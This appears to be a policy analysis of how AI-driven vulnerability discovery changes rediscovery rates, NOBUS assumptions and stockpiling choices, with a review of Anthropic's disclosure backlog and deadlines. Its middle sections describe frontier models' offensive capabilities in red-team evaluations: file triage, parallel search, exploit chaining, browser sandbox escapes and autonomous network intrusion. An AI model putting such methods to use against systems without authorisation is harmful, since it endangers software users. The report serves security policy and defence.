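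The two studies found different rates largely because they counted different things. Skilled people had already turned RAND's flaws into exploits, and about 60 percent of those flaws were in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. A RAND flaw counted only if somebody made public what a private group was keeping secret. In *Taking Stock*, any two finders were enough, and one of them could be Google's fuzzer, a program that feeds junk data to software until it crashes. Herr and colleagues accepted that these differences explained much of the gap, but still thought RAND's 90-day figure of under 1 percent was too low. In their data, other people reported 9.5 percent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 percent of the Android flaws again within three months. Using the 13 percent implied by RAND's average lifetime nearly closes the gap, but that is partly luck, because 12.7 percent is not a true yearly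 rate.

The VEP's board most needs to know how often a hostile state finds a flaw that the United States is keeping secret, but neither study could measure this. RAND had no data on a rival's stockpile and used public discoveries instead, which Ablon and Bogart call a weak assumption. Herr and colleagues found one piece of direct evidence in the Shadow Brokers leak, which included five serious NSA flaws. Someone had previously caught one of the five in use, and the vendor had patched it. The researchers warned against reading much into one flaw out of five.

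### How the risk adds up

An agency that keeps a flaw secret often does so for years, and the risk grows with time. If the yearly chance of rediscovery stays at p, the chance of rediscovery within T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T. Over five years, this is about 25 percent when p is 5.7 percent and about 67 percent when p is 20 percent.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes rediscovery ten times as fast. Each year would then contain as much searching as ten years used to, so the yearly chance of rediscovery would rise from 5.7 percent to 1 − (1 − 0.057)^10, or about 44 percent. Simply multiplying the percentage by ten would be wrong, because a 20 percent chance would become 200 percent.

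| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Basis | Chance within five years | Yearly cost of secrecy in the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart, yearly check of a stockpile | 25% | $7.7 million: keep |
| 13% | Implied by the average life in the same study | 52% | $15 million: disclose |
| 20% | Close to the Android rate of Herr and colleagues | 67% | $22 million: disclose |
| 44% | 5.7%, with an assumed tenfold speed-up | 95% | $46 million: disclose |

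The NSA's best choice in the hypothetical case changes once p rises from 5.7 to 8 percent, which takes a speed-up of about 1.4 times, far less than tenfold. If the flaw were worth $100 million a year, keeping it secret would be the best choice in every row.

A constant p is also a simplification. Some flaws are much easier to find than others, so a flaw that has stayed secret for five years is probably one of the harder ones. With AI, the risk is likely to jump whenever a better model comes out.

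### Whether different models find the same flaws

Maintainers of open-source software report that different people now often find the same bug at about the same time. Willy Tarreau helps maintain the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In a comment reposted by Willison (2026), he wrote that the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, and five to ten a day in early 2026. Most of the new reports were correct, and every day different people reported the same bug, which he said had never happened before. Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that such duplicates reached the kernel team within the few days it took to merge a fix. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, had also seen independent groups using language models find the same bugs. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*,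 the kernel project has since changed its documentation to state that several researchers often find such bugs "on the same day".

Epoch AI, a research group, counted about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. In principle, these could all be different flaws, so the increase alone doesn't show that rediscovery has risen. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, gave a more useful estimate in the mailing-list debate: "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs now arrive more than once. Compared with the 12.7 percent in *Taking Stock*, that would mean rediscovery has become about three times as fast. A threefold speed-up would raise 5.7 percent to about 16 percent. The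 estimate is one developer's rough guess about one program, but it is the closest available to a before-and-after comparison.

Controlled tests have had more mixed results. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva et al., 2026) tested whether ten small, cheap models could find 95 flaws that the researchers' company had already found with its own AI system. The best model found 65, and an open-weight model found 62. When the models were given a short briefing on the code, 21 of the flaws were found by all ten models and 11 by none. But the researchers had told the models which files to examine, and a rival searching a whole operating system would not have that help. Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in programs written in C, the language of much of the basic software that an intelligence agency would want to attack.

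In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), three models available in May each made 18 attempts on six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos. GPT-5.5 succeeded five times, Claude Opus 4.7 once, and the open-weight Kimi K2 never.

The strongest evidence against rapid rediscovery comes from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*. They gave seven models the compiled Windows code without its source and left them to search for flaws. For 77 of the 110 findings of unknown flaws, another model had already inspected the same function (a small unit of the program) and never reported a bug there. One capable model may therefore miss a flaw that another finds in the same code.

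A better model seems to find most of the flaws an older one found, at least within one model family. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. The overlap was smaller in *CyberGym* (2025), where GPT-4.1 found seven unknown flaws in an open-ended search and GPT-5 found 22, with four in common. If newer models find most of what older ones found and more, an agency can keep a flaw from rivals with weaker models only until those rivals catch up. Some flaws may stay secret longer, because models seem to miss many of the same ones. All eight AI agents in the code review study missed the same 23 flaws, far more than if their mistakes were independent.

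The evidence supports a clear rise in the rediscovery of flaws in open-source code that many people are searching with similar tools. It does not establish a tenfold rise, and nobody has published a rediscovery rate for the sort of flaw an intelligence agency would choose to keep secret.

### Nobody but us

The NSA calls a flaw NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", if it believes only the United States can exploit it. In terms of the rule, the agency thinks p is close to zero. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of an encryption weakness that takes four acres of supercomputers to exploit. He argued that if no one else has the computers, the agency has no duty to get the weakness patched.

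The need for large amounts of computing power is still a good reason to expect exclusivity, but only against rivals who lack it, and only until someone finds a method that needs less of it. Rare access may be a longer-lasting reason. Some attacks require the ability to intercept traffic on particular undersea cables or compel an American company to hand over data, which a foreign agency does not gain by running a better model.

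Secret knowledge can also prevent others from exploiting a flaw. If an exploit requires a well-chosen secret key that only the NSA holds, a model cannot work out the key by reading the program. Someone could still steal the key, so q matters more than p for such a flaw. Superior mathematics is a less secure advantage. Herr and colleagues mention a common belief that the NSA's mathematical strength gives it an unusual number of cryptographic flaws, but AI models have now found such flaws too.

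Many ordinary software flaws could be NOBUS only because few people had the skill and patience to find them, and that reason is now weak. Kim and colleagues, a university team, spent about $53,500 on model use to find 146 previously unknown flaws in parts of Windows, though some may do no more than crash the machine. A foreign intelligence service could easily afford the same search. For now the best models have a real lead. In the main comparison, the leading model found 116 flaws, while the open-weight models found only 13 to 19 each. A government with the leading model might therefore be the only one to know about some flaws for a while, but that would depend on its rivals' models staying behind.

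The NSA can test a NOBUS claim by searching the same program with models that its rivals might have. The claim is false if any model finds the flaw, but a failure to find it is weaker evidence, because the same model finds different flaws on different runs. In *HoF-Bench*, one pass found on average 68 percent of the flaws that the same model found in four passes. The agency would need to run several models many times and repeat the test as new models came out.

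### When exploits are easy to replace

The same abundance that raises p may also lower V. If an agency can soon replace a flaw it discloses, it loses only the access to the ministry it would have had while looking for another, plus the cost of building and testing the new exploit. If a model lets the NSA replace its exploit in a week, V in the invented case might fall from $10 million to perhaps $500,000. Disclosure would then be the better choice even at RAND's low rate of 5.7 percent. The agency could also stockpile fewer exploits, leaving less for a thief to take. Even before AI, Ablon and Bogart thought that a few backups for each product might be enough, and that an agency could disclose similar flaws to the vendor if doing so would not expose the one it was using.

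However, abundance also weakens the case for disclosure. If the document program has fifty more flaws like this one, a criminal can use another after this one is patched, so the hospital gains little from the patch. H therefore falls along with V. Ablon and Bogart acknowledge that someone who believes flaws are plentiful might reasonably conclude that stockpiling is acceptable. Rescorla had argued more generally in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005) that finding and patching flaws did little good in the long run.

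The case for disclosing flaws is stronger when the agency can disclose many at once, as even Aitel and Tait conceded. If it reports most of the fifty flaws together and the vendor fixes them, an attacker has far fewer left to find, and the NSA can still get in through one of the rest. But on a well-defended phone, a good model may find only one usable route in a year of searching, so that route is hard to replace and V stays high.

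## How frontier models find and exploit vulnerabilities, and whether the supply runs out

An agency that discloses a flaw can replace it cheaply only if its model keeps finding others. That depends on how well the model searches and how many flaws remain in software. AI companies have published a good deal about how their models search, but the number of undiscovered flaws can only be estimated.

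### From source code to a working exploit

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method Anthropic's researchers used to find vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code on a computer with no internet connection and gave the model a short instruction that amounts to asking it to find a vulnerability. The model then did most of the work.

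The model first grades every source file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while code that reads documents from untrusted sources gets a 5. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, each on its own file, starting with the highest-graded files. Without this division, they might report the same flaw hundreds of times.

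Each copy of the model reads its file, lists mistakes the programmer may have made, and runs the program to test each one. Memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved, are the easiest to confirm. A standard tool detects them automatically, so false alarms are rare. Firefox's developers confirmed all 112 bugs that Anthropic sent them from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. A missing permission check is harder to confirm because the program runs normally while it lets the wrong person in, so the model has to work out what the programmers intended.

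Another copy of the model then reads the report and filters out flaws that matter only in obscure situations. Anthropic sends its most serious findings to outside specialists for checking. In 198 reports, they gave the same severity rating as the model 89 percent of the time and came within one level of it 98 percent of the time. This suggests that models could do more of the grading, and Anthropic has said that it may eventually have to relax its human review. But the agreement may not hold for less serious findings.

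The last stage is turning the flaw into an exploit, which the model did with no human help in some of Anthropic's tests. Engineers without formal security training asked the model for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a working exploit the next morning. The model does not always succeed. For example, it found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' machines separate, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

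People still choose the targets, build the software that runs the copies of the model, check the findings, and write and install the patches. Defenders do most of this work. An attacker doesn't need to persuade a maintainer that a flaw is real or write a fix that breaks nothing else. To check a finding, the attacker only needs to see that the exploit works.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

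Anthropic's best-known result compares how well Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 could exploit Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript, the language of web pages, and Mozilla had fixed them all in Firefox 148. Anthropic then asked each model to write exploits for Firefox 147. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

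The 181 exploits targeted flaws that were already known and patched, so they were not zero-days, and several exploits could use the same flaw. An online copy of the model's system card, *Section 3*, describes the test as 250 attempts on 50 categories of crash. If the 181 successes come from those attempts, the success rate was 72 percent. The models attacked a test version of the program without Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer and that a real attacker would also have to get through. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview got through a web browser's sandbox in a separate case by chaining four flaws.

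The gap between the two models was much smaller at the earlier stage of reproducing known flaws. On CyberGym, which tests models on 1,507 of them, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. Models could already locate flaws well before 2026, and Mythos Preview's main advance was in exploiting them. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to combine partial exploits into complete attacks. That ability matters more to a government than a rise in the number of bugs, because an agency needs an exploit to read a target's documents.

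Another Anthropic test gives a better idea of how often a search succeeds. The researchers ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where data comes into a program, in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories and a handful in the middle ones. It took full control of ten fully patched programs, or about one success for every 700 runs. Opus 4.6 did not take full control of any.

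Runs are cheap enough to make those odds attractive. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. Each finding therefore cost a few hundred dollars, close to the roughly $370 per flaw that Kim and colleagues paid in their search of Windows. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. That flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. In Linux, the model combined known flaws into an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. This cost under $2,000 and took less than a day, compared with a median of 22 days for the skilled people in RAND's study. These prices cover only the use of the model, not the staff who designed the tests and checked the results.

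Five months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) went further, rating GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating no earlier OpenAI model had received. A model earns it if, without step-by-step human guidance, it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal.

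Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

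This is strong evidence that Astra can produce zero-day exploits against serious targets. It is weaker evidence for "many" such systems, because OpenAI describes only a few successes and does not say how often the model failed. Astra also had the access provided by Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defensive security work, which ordinary customers do not have. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside test in which Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges on real software and hardware, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14 and 17 percent in each group. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

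### A simulated company network

Britain's AI Security Institute tests how models use these skills once they are inside a network by having them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of the institute's earlier networks, the institute reported. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average.

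The institute then built a harder network, Zero Energy. In earlier networks, the designers had planted a chain of weaknesses for the model to find. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), nobody had deliberately planted a way into Zero Energy, and its design had passed a security review. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

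The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed the intruder within five hours and locked it out. The safeguards would have hindered an ordinary customer, though not someone with a copy of the weights. The result is also weak evidence of how many zero-days a model can supply, since an intruder can often get through a network by using badly configured accounts instead.

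### Doubts about the results

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, outsiders could check very little. More than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so the company kept their details secret. For the flaws it mentioned, Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of the documents describing them. These would later prove that the company had held the documents in April, but not that their contents were correct.

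The security company Aisle raised a different doubt by replicating some of the published finds with small models. If small models can do the same work, restricting Mythos Preview achieves little, because almost anyone can already run them. But Aisle's replication had the same weakness as *HoF-Bench*, because someone who replicates a published find knows that the flaw exists and where it is, and can skip the search through thousands of files.

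Later tests showed a clearer advantage for large models. In Kim and colleagues' open-ended search of Windows, the leading model found at least six times as many flaws as any open-weight one. The gap was also large in exploit writing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites US government tests in which Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Such leads may be short, since the best Chinese models perform about as well on cyber tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier. Aisle's result still matters for rediscovery, because a cheap model may be enough to find a flaw once a patch or rumour reveals where to look.

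Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a very widely used program for transferring data, reported that Mythos Preview's search of curl led to only one confirmed vulnerability, of low severity. Other AI tools had already searched the code, and Stenberg's team had fixed the flaws those tools found. In contrast, disclosures by large software companies later rose steeply after they got the model. These results are compatible, because curl is a small program that many people have searched, while an operating system or a browser contains far more code. Still, the curl result is a reason to doubt that a model can find serious flaws in whatever program its user chooses.

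Critics have pointed to a claimed find that was already in the training data, so the model may have remembered the flaw instead of discovering it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of old Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. They argue that a genuine zero-day avoids this problem because nobody has written about it. This holds if the flaw really is new, though a programmer's mistake in one product often resembles an old mistake in another. OpenAI's test on recent V8 flaws, with its two unreported zero-days, makes memory an unlikely explanation for the results as a whole.

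### Sparse or dense

The disappointing search of curl bears on a question the security writer Bruce Schneier asked in a 2014 article in The Atlantic, which was whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one makes the software noticeably safer if they are sparse, but makes no real difference if they are dense.

Dan Geer, then the chief information security officer of In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, took up the question at the Black Hat security conference that August. He said that removing one flaw is a real improvement if there are only six, but has no detectable effect if there are six thousand. He thought flaws were sparse enough that the US government should offer ten times the going price for every flaw on the market and publish them all. Other countries' stockpiles would then lose much of their value as vendors patched the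 same flaws. If flaws were dense, the government would spend a great deal of money and rival agencies would find others.

*Milk or Wine* (2006), by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, examined fifteen versions of OpenBSD over seven and a half years and recorded when each reported flaw had entered the code. About 61 percent of the lines in the latest version were foundational, meaning that they predated the first version studied and had not changed since. Of the reported flaws, 62 percent also predated that first version. Reports of these foundational flaws showed a statistically significant decline, whereas the rate should have stayed the same if the old code had contained an almost unlimited number of them. The decline was slow, with the median foundational flaw surviving for at least 2.6 years after the start of the study period.

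This is evidence that flaws can run low in a carefully maintained program, contrary to Rescorla's view that patching does little good. But Ozment and Schechter could count only reported flaws, and reports may fall because people search less or because the remaining flaws are too hard for them to find. For example, the OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found is in a feature added in 1998, so it was present for most of the period they studied, and people searched the code for another two decades without noticing it. The old code had become safer against the people searching it at the time, but there were still dozens of findings for a better searcher to make.

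Whether flaws in a program are sparse or dense therefore depends on the model searching it, because one model can find almost none where the next finds many.

### A simple balance

The number of flaws in a program changes from year to year as follows:

flaws next year = flaws now + flaws in new code − flaws found and fixed

Only fixing a flaw removes it. If the NSA finds the flaw in the document program and keeps it secret, it gains an exploit, but the program still has as many flaws as before.

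Suppose the document program contains 200 flaws, and the best available model can find 100 of them. Each year it finds half of the flaws within its reach, and the company fixes them all. New code adds 20 flaws a year, ten of them within the model's reach. In the first year the model finds 50, which leaves 200 + 20 − 50 = 170 flaws. Of those, 60 are within its reach (the 50 it missed and ten new ones), so it finds 30 in the second year.

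Now suppose a better model comes out at the end of each year and can reach a fifth of the flaws its predecessor couldn't reach. After the first year, 110 flaws are out of reach, so the new model adds 22 to the 60 within reach. In the second year it finds 41 flaws instead of 30.

| Year | Same model: found | Same model: left at year's end | Better model each year: found | Better model each year: left at year's end |
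|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 170 | 50 | 170 |
| 2 | 30 | 160 | 41 | 149 |
| 3 | 20 | 160 | 35 | 134 |
| 4 | 15 | 165 | 31 | 122 |
| 5 | 13 | 173 | 29 | 113 |
| Long run | 10 | rises by 10 a year | 20 | 80 |

With the same model, the number of flaws found each year falls quickly towards ten, the number of reachable flaws that programmers add each year. Searching harder would speed up the fall without raising that long-run figure. The total number of flaws in the program falls at first but starts to rise in the fourth year, because flaws that the model cannot reach build up. Nobody running that model would notice the rise, because the model would still find fewer flaws every year.

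Better models slow the decline and double the long-run yield. Each new model also brings a one-time gain from old code, because it can find flaws that have been there for years. The supply never falls to zero while programmers keep making mistakes, but most of the flaws found in the first few years come from a backlog of old mistakes that can be used up only once.

The numbers are invented, and the model ignores, among other things, that companies delete old code, patches sometimes create new flaws, and no vendor fixes everything at once. The number of new flaws could also change a lot. Carlini and colleagues expect that developers will eventually use AI models to catch bugs before releasing code, which would reduce the long-run supply. But the supply could grow if AI lets companies write far more code and they check it less carefully.

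The balance also makes a lead over others valuable to anyone who wants exploits. If the document company runs the same model as the NSA and fixes what it finds, the NSA can use only the flaws the company has not yet found or patched. An agency that kept using an old model would find fewer and fewer flaws in well-maintained programs. It could still find flaws in the many products whose makers neither search for them nor patch them.

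### Disclosures and attacks in 2026

If new models can find old flaws that people missed, disclosures should jump soon after the models are released. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) cites a September report from the Google Threat Intelligence Group in which the number of new vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August.

The balance would also imply a later decline if no better model followed, but eight months of data are too few to show one, especially in a year with several new models. AI also does not account for the whole increase. Greig (2026), in *Google*, notes that submissions to the main US vulnerability database grew by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and were a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. Both increases came before Mythos Preview was announced in April. Many of the 2026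 disclosures also came from a few vendors, including the business software company Oracle and the router maker Totolink.

Google's researchers identified some flaws that AI had probably found, and these were more serious than the others. Half would let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26 percent of the others. Google rated 39 percent of the AI finds as low risk, compared with 69 percent of the rest. The researchers attributed much of the difference to research programmes that use AI tools on sensitive code. The public record misses many AI finds because it has no standard label for them and because cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without publishing anything.

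Attackers have not kept up with the number of vulnerabilities being disclosed. Google observed attacks using only 0.23 percent of those disclosed in 2026. But the number they exploit is rising. Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, an increase from about 10.6 a month to 17.6. Zero-days rose from an average of eight a month to eleven, so they account for about three of the seven extra vulnerabilities a month, and N-days account for the other four.

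Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks criminals may find it easier to have AI tools analyse patches and published reports than to look for new zero-days. For example, an AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more were using it within a week. That flaw counts as fixed in the balance once the vendor issues a patch, even though some customers may still be exposed.

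Zero-day attacks rose during the same months that defenders were finding record numbers of flaws. If flaws were sparse and defenders were quickly removing the ones attackers wanted, zero-day attacks should eventually fall. Google's figures do not show a fall yet, but they cover all vendors, most of which did not have the best models.

### The companies with early access

In November 2026, Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, ran a sharper test comparing companies that had Mythos Preview with companies that did not. The companies with access were the twelve launch partners of Project Glasswing, plus IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei and Lenovo, which Anthropic's terms barred from using any of its models. Mosk counted the vulnerabilities disclosed in each firm's products in the six months before the launch and the six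 months after, from October 2025 to September 2026, and measured how much more the count grew for the Glasswing firms than for the Chinese firms. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups and of any change that affected both equally.

Disclosures at the Glasswing firms rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month, from an average of 29 before the launch. High-impact flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times their earlier level. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm rose about as much as flaws that are easy to check, which is evidence against the idea that models find only simple memory errors.

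The estimate depends heavily on the comparison group, however. When Mosk used 26 large firms outside China instead, the estimated increase was only about 40 percent, and statistically weaker. That comparison ends in May because some of those firms may have received access in June, so it misses the summer, when the effect at the Glasswing firms grew. But the lower estimate also suggests that large Western firms were finding more flaws anyway, perhaps with other AI tools. Chinese firms are smaller on average and disclose under different rules, so the 120 percent increase probably should not be attributed to Mythos Preview alone.

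The Glasswing firms' own teams account for part of the increase. They published about four flaws per firm each month before they had access and 32 afterwards. The median time between reserving a public identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests the firms were not releasing a backlog of old reports. They also did not take longer to fix the flaws that one large outside programme reported to them. However, Mosk could observe only disclosed flaws. Anthropic's partners had found thousands more that they had not disclosed, and fixing those may be the bottleneck.

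The most interesting evidence on supply concerns outside researchers, who search Glasswing firms' products for rewards and had no access to Mythos Preview. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in code from other non-Chinese vendors.

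The total number of outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had received no credit in 2024. These newcomers were apparently finding plenty of flaws in the same code with public AI models. The established researchers may have moved because they expected more competition, rather than because the firms had already removed the easy flaws, and some of their decline had begun before the launch. Nothing here suggests that the largest software companies' code was close to running out of flaws by September.

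The figures on attacks are harder to interpret. The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds compared with the Chinese firms, from a starting point of 1.4 percent. The share that attackers were already using at disclosure fell by about 70 percent. But the number of exploited flaws did not change. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The shares fell because the firms also disclosed many more flaws that nobody was attacking.

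Mosk draws the same distinction and calls the fall in the percentage suggestive. The extra flaws did not lead to the surge of attacks that some people had feared when Anthropic started the programme. There is also no sign so far that defenders found the particular flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. Because so few flaws were exploited, the study could rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

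A benefit may still appear later. Before the programme launched, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so it could not have stopped them. If the Glasswing firms are now removing flaws that attackers would have found in 2027, zero-day attacks on their products should fall below the current rate of about four a month. If the rate doesn't fall while disclosures remain high, flaws are probably still plentiful for the attackers who matter most.

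## The undisclosed vulnerabilities that AI companies hold

An AI company that intends to report every software flaw it finds can still hold thousands of undisclosed ones, because its models find flaws faster than people can check and fix them. The best evidence of this is Anthropic's public dashboard, which counts the flaws its models have found in open-source software and tracks their progress toward a patch.

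### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

These are the dashboard's counts for the year to November 2, 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
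| Known to be patched | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model produces, before anyone has checked it. Six outside firms check some candidates before they go to maintainers, and Anthropic sends others directly, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

Of the 5,087 reported flaws, 629 have been patched, leaving 4,458 with no known fix. These are no longer zero-days, since the maintainers have been warned, but an attacker who learned of a real one could still use it against anyone who runs the affected program.

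The confirmed flaws that Anthropic has not yet reported are closer to a stockpile. The firms confirmed 6,009 findings and Anthropic reported 1,862 after review, so up to 4,147 were still unreported. The true number is lower, because the firms also count a finding as confirmed if someone else has already reported the bug or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Anthropic gives no exact figure, but acknowledges that there are many such flaws and it lacks the capacity to report them. If only a tenth of the 4,147 were new and worth fixing, Anthropic would hold about 400, compared with the dozens that Healey's estimate implied for the NSA. The flaws the NSA holds are probably more useful for spying, though, because it chooses ones that work against its targets and builds exploits for them.

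Another 28,365 candidates had been neither reviewed nor reported, assuming that no directly reported finding also went through review. The firms confirmed 94.2 percent of what they reviewed, but it would be a mistake to apply that rate to the rest and count nearly 27,000 more real flaws. The reviewed candidates are not a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious, and several candidates may turn out to be the same bug. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reports after discovering that many were duplicates of its own findings.

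The share of reported flaws with a known patch, about 12 percent, is also hard to interpret. More than two thirds of the reports went out after the dashboard opened in May, so many maintainers have had little time to respond. Some direct reports are probably false alarms that need no patch. The share for reviewed reports is at most 34 percent, which assumes that all 629 patches fixed flaws the firms had reviewed.

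The backlog is growing. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity's analysis for VulnCheck, gives the dashboard's May totals as 23,019 candidates and 1,596 reports. By November there were 14,947 more candidates but only 3,491 more reports. Garrity had calculated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through the May backlog at its early pace if no new candidates arrived, but more than four have since arrived for every report sent.

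Hiring more reviewers would help Anthropic check its findings, but maintainers also have to check the reports they receive. PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, relies on a small group of volunteers and paid contractors. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that one of them reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict. Between July 1 and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports, from all sources, that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. When Anthropic reduces its own backlog by sending findings it hasn't checked, it may leave maintainers with more of this work.

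Letting models do more of the grading would also save time, and Claude and the outside firms agree closely on less serious flaws too. On the dashboard, the firms agreed with 91 percent of Claude's medium ratings. But they agreed with only 170 of its 302 critical ratings, so a maintainer who trusted those ratings would treat too many bugs as emergencies.

### Deadlines that start with the report

Anthropic's 30- and 45-day disclosure periods apply only to reports sent from January 1, 2027. Until then, the limit is 90 days for every flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) attributes the change to the rising rate of rediscovery. The 90-day limit made sense when a reported flaw was likely to stay private for months, but the company no longer expects that. Anthropic gives no rediscovery rate, but it has access to far more findings than most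 outsiders, and it is acting on the trend even though this somewhat strains its relations with maintainers.

The company is shortening two other periods. If a maintainer does not answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch is out, Anthropic will give users 30 days instead of 45 to install it before publishing full technical details. If attackers are already using a flaw, the limit stays at seven days.

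The deadlines in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* have many exceptions. A maintainer who is making progress can get a 14-day extension, and a further seven days when attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic can also adjust deadlines for unusually complex fixes, and it will negotiate a schedule for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet protocol specifications.

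A larger gap is that the new disclosure periods do not cover findings that no person has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to them. Direct reports make up 63 percent of the total on the dashboard. Someone at Anthropic may have reviewed some of these, but it is unclear when, or whether, the public will learn the details of the others.

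All these periods begin when Anthropic sends a report. Before that, the company promises only to notify maintainers as soon as possible after finding a flaw. A confirmed flaw can therefore wait in the backlog for a year without Anthropic missing a deadline, while nobody who could fix it knows about it.

### What outsiders can check

The dashboard includes a public ledger of cryptographic fingerprints, like the ones Anthropic published with its first Mythos results. For each finding, Anthropic writes a document identifying the affected project, describing the flaw and its location, and listing the steps to reproduce it. Anthropic then runs the document through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of 128 characters. Nobody can recover the text from the fingerprint, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint.

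At first Anthropic publishes only the fingerprint and a date. After it reports the flaw, it adds the severity and the date of discovery. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the document, and anyone can run the same function on it and compare the result with the fingerprint.

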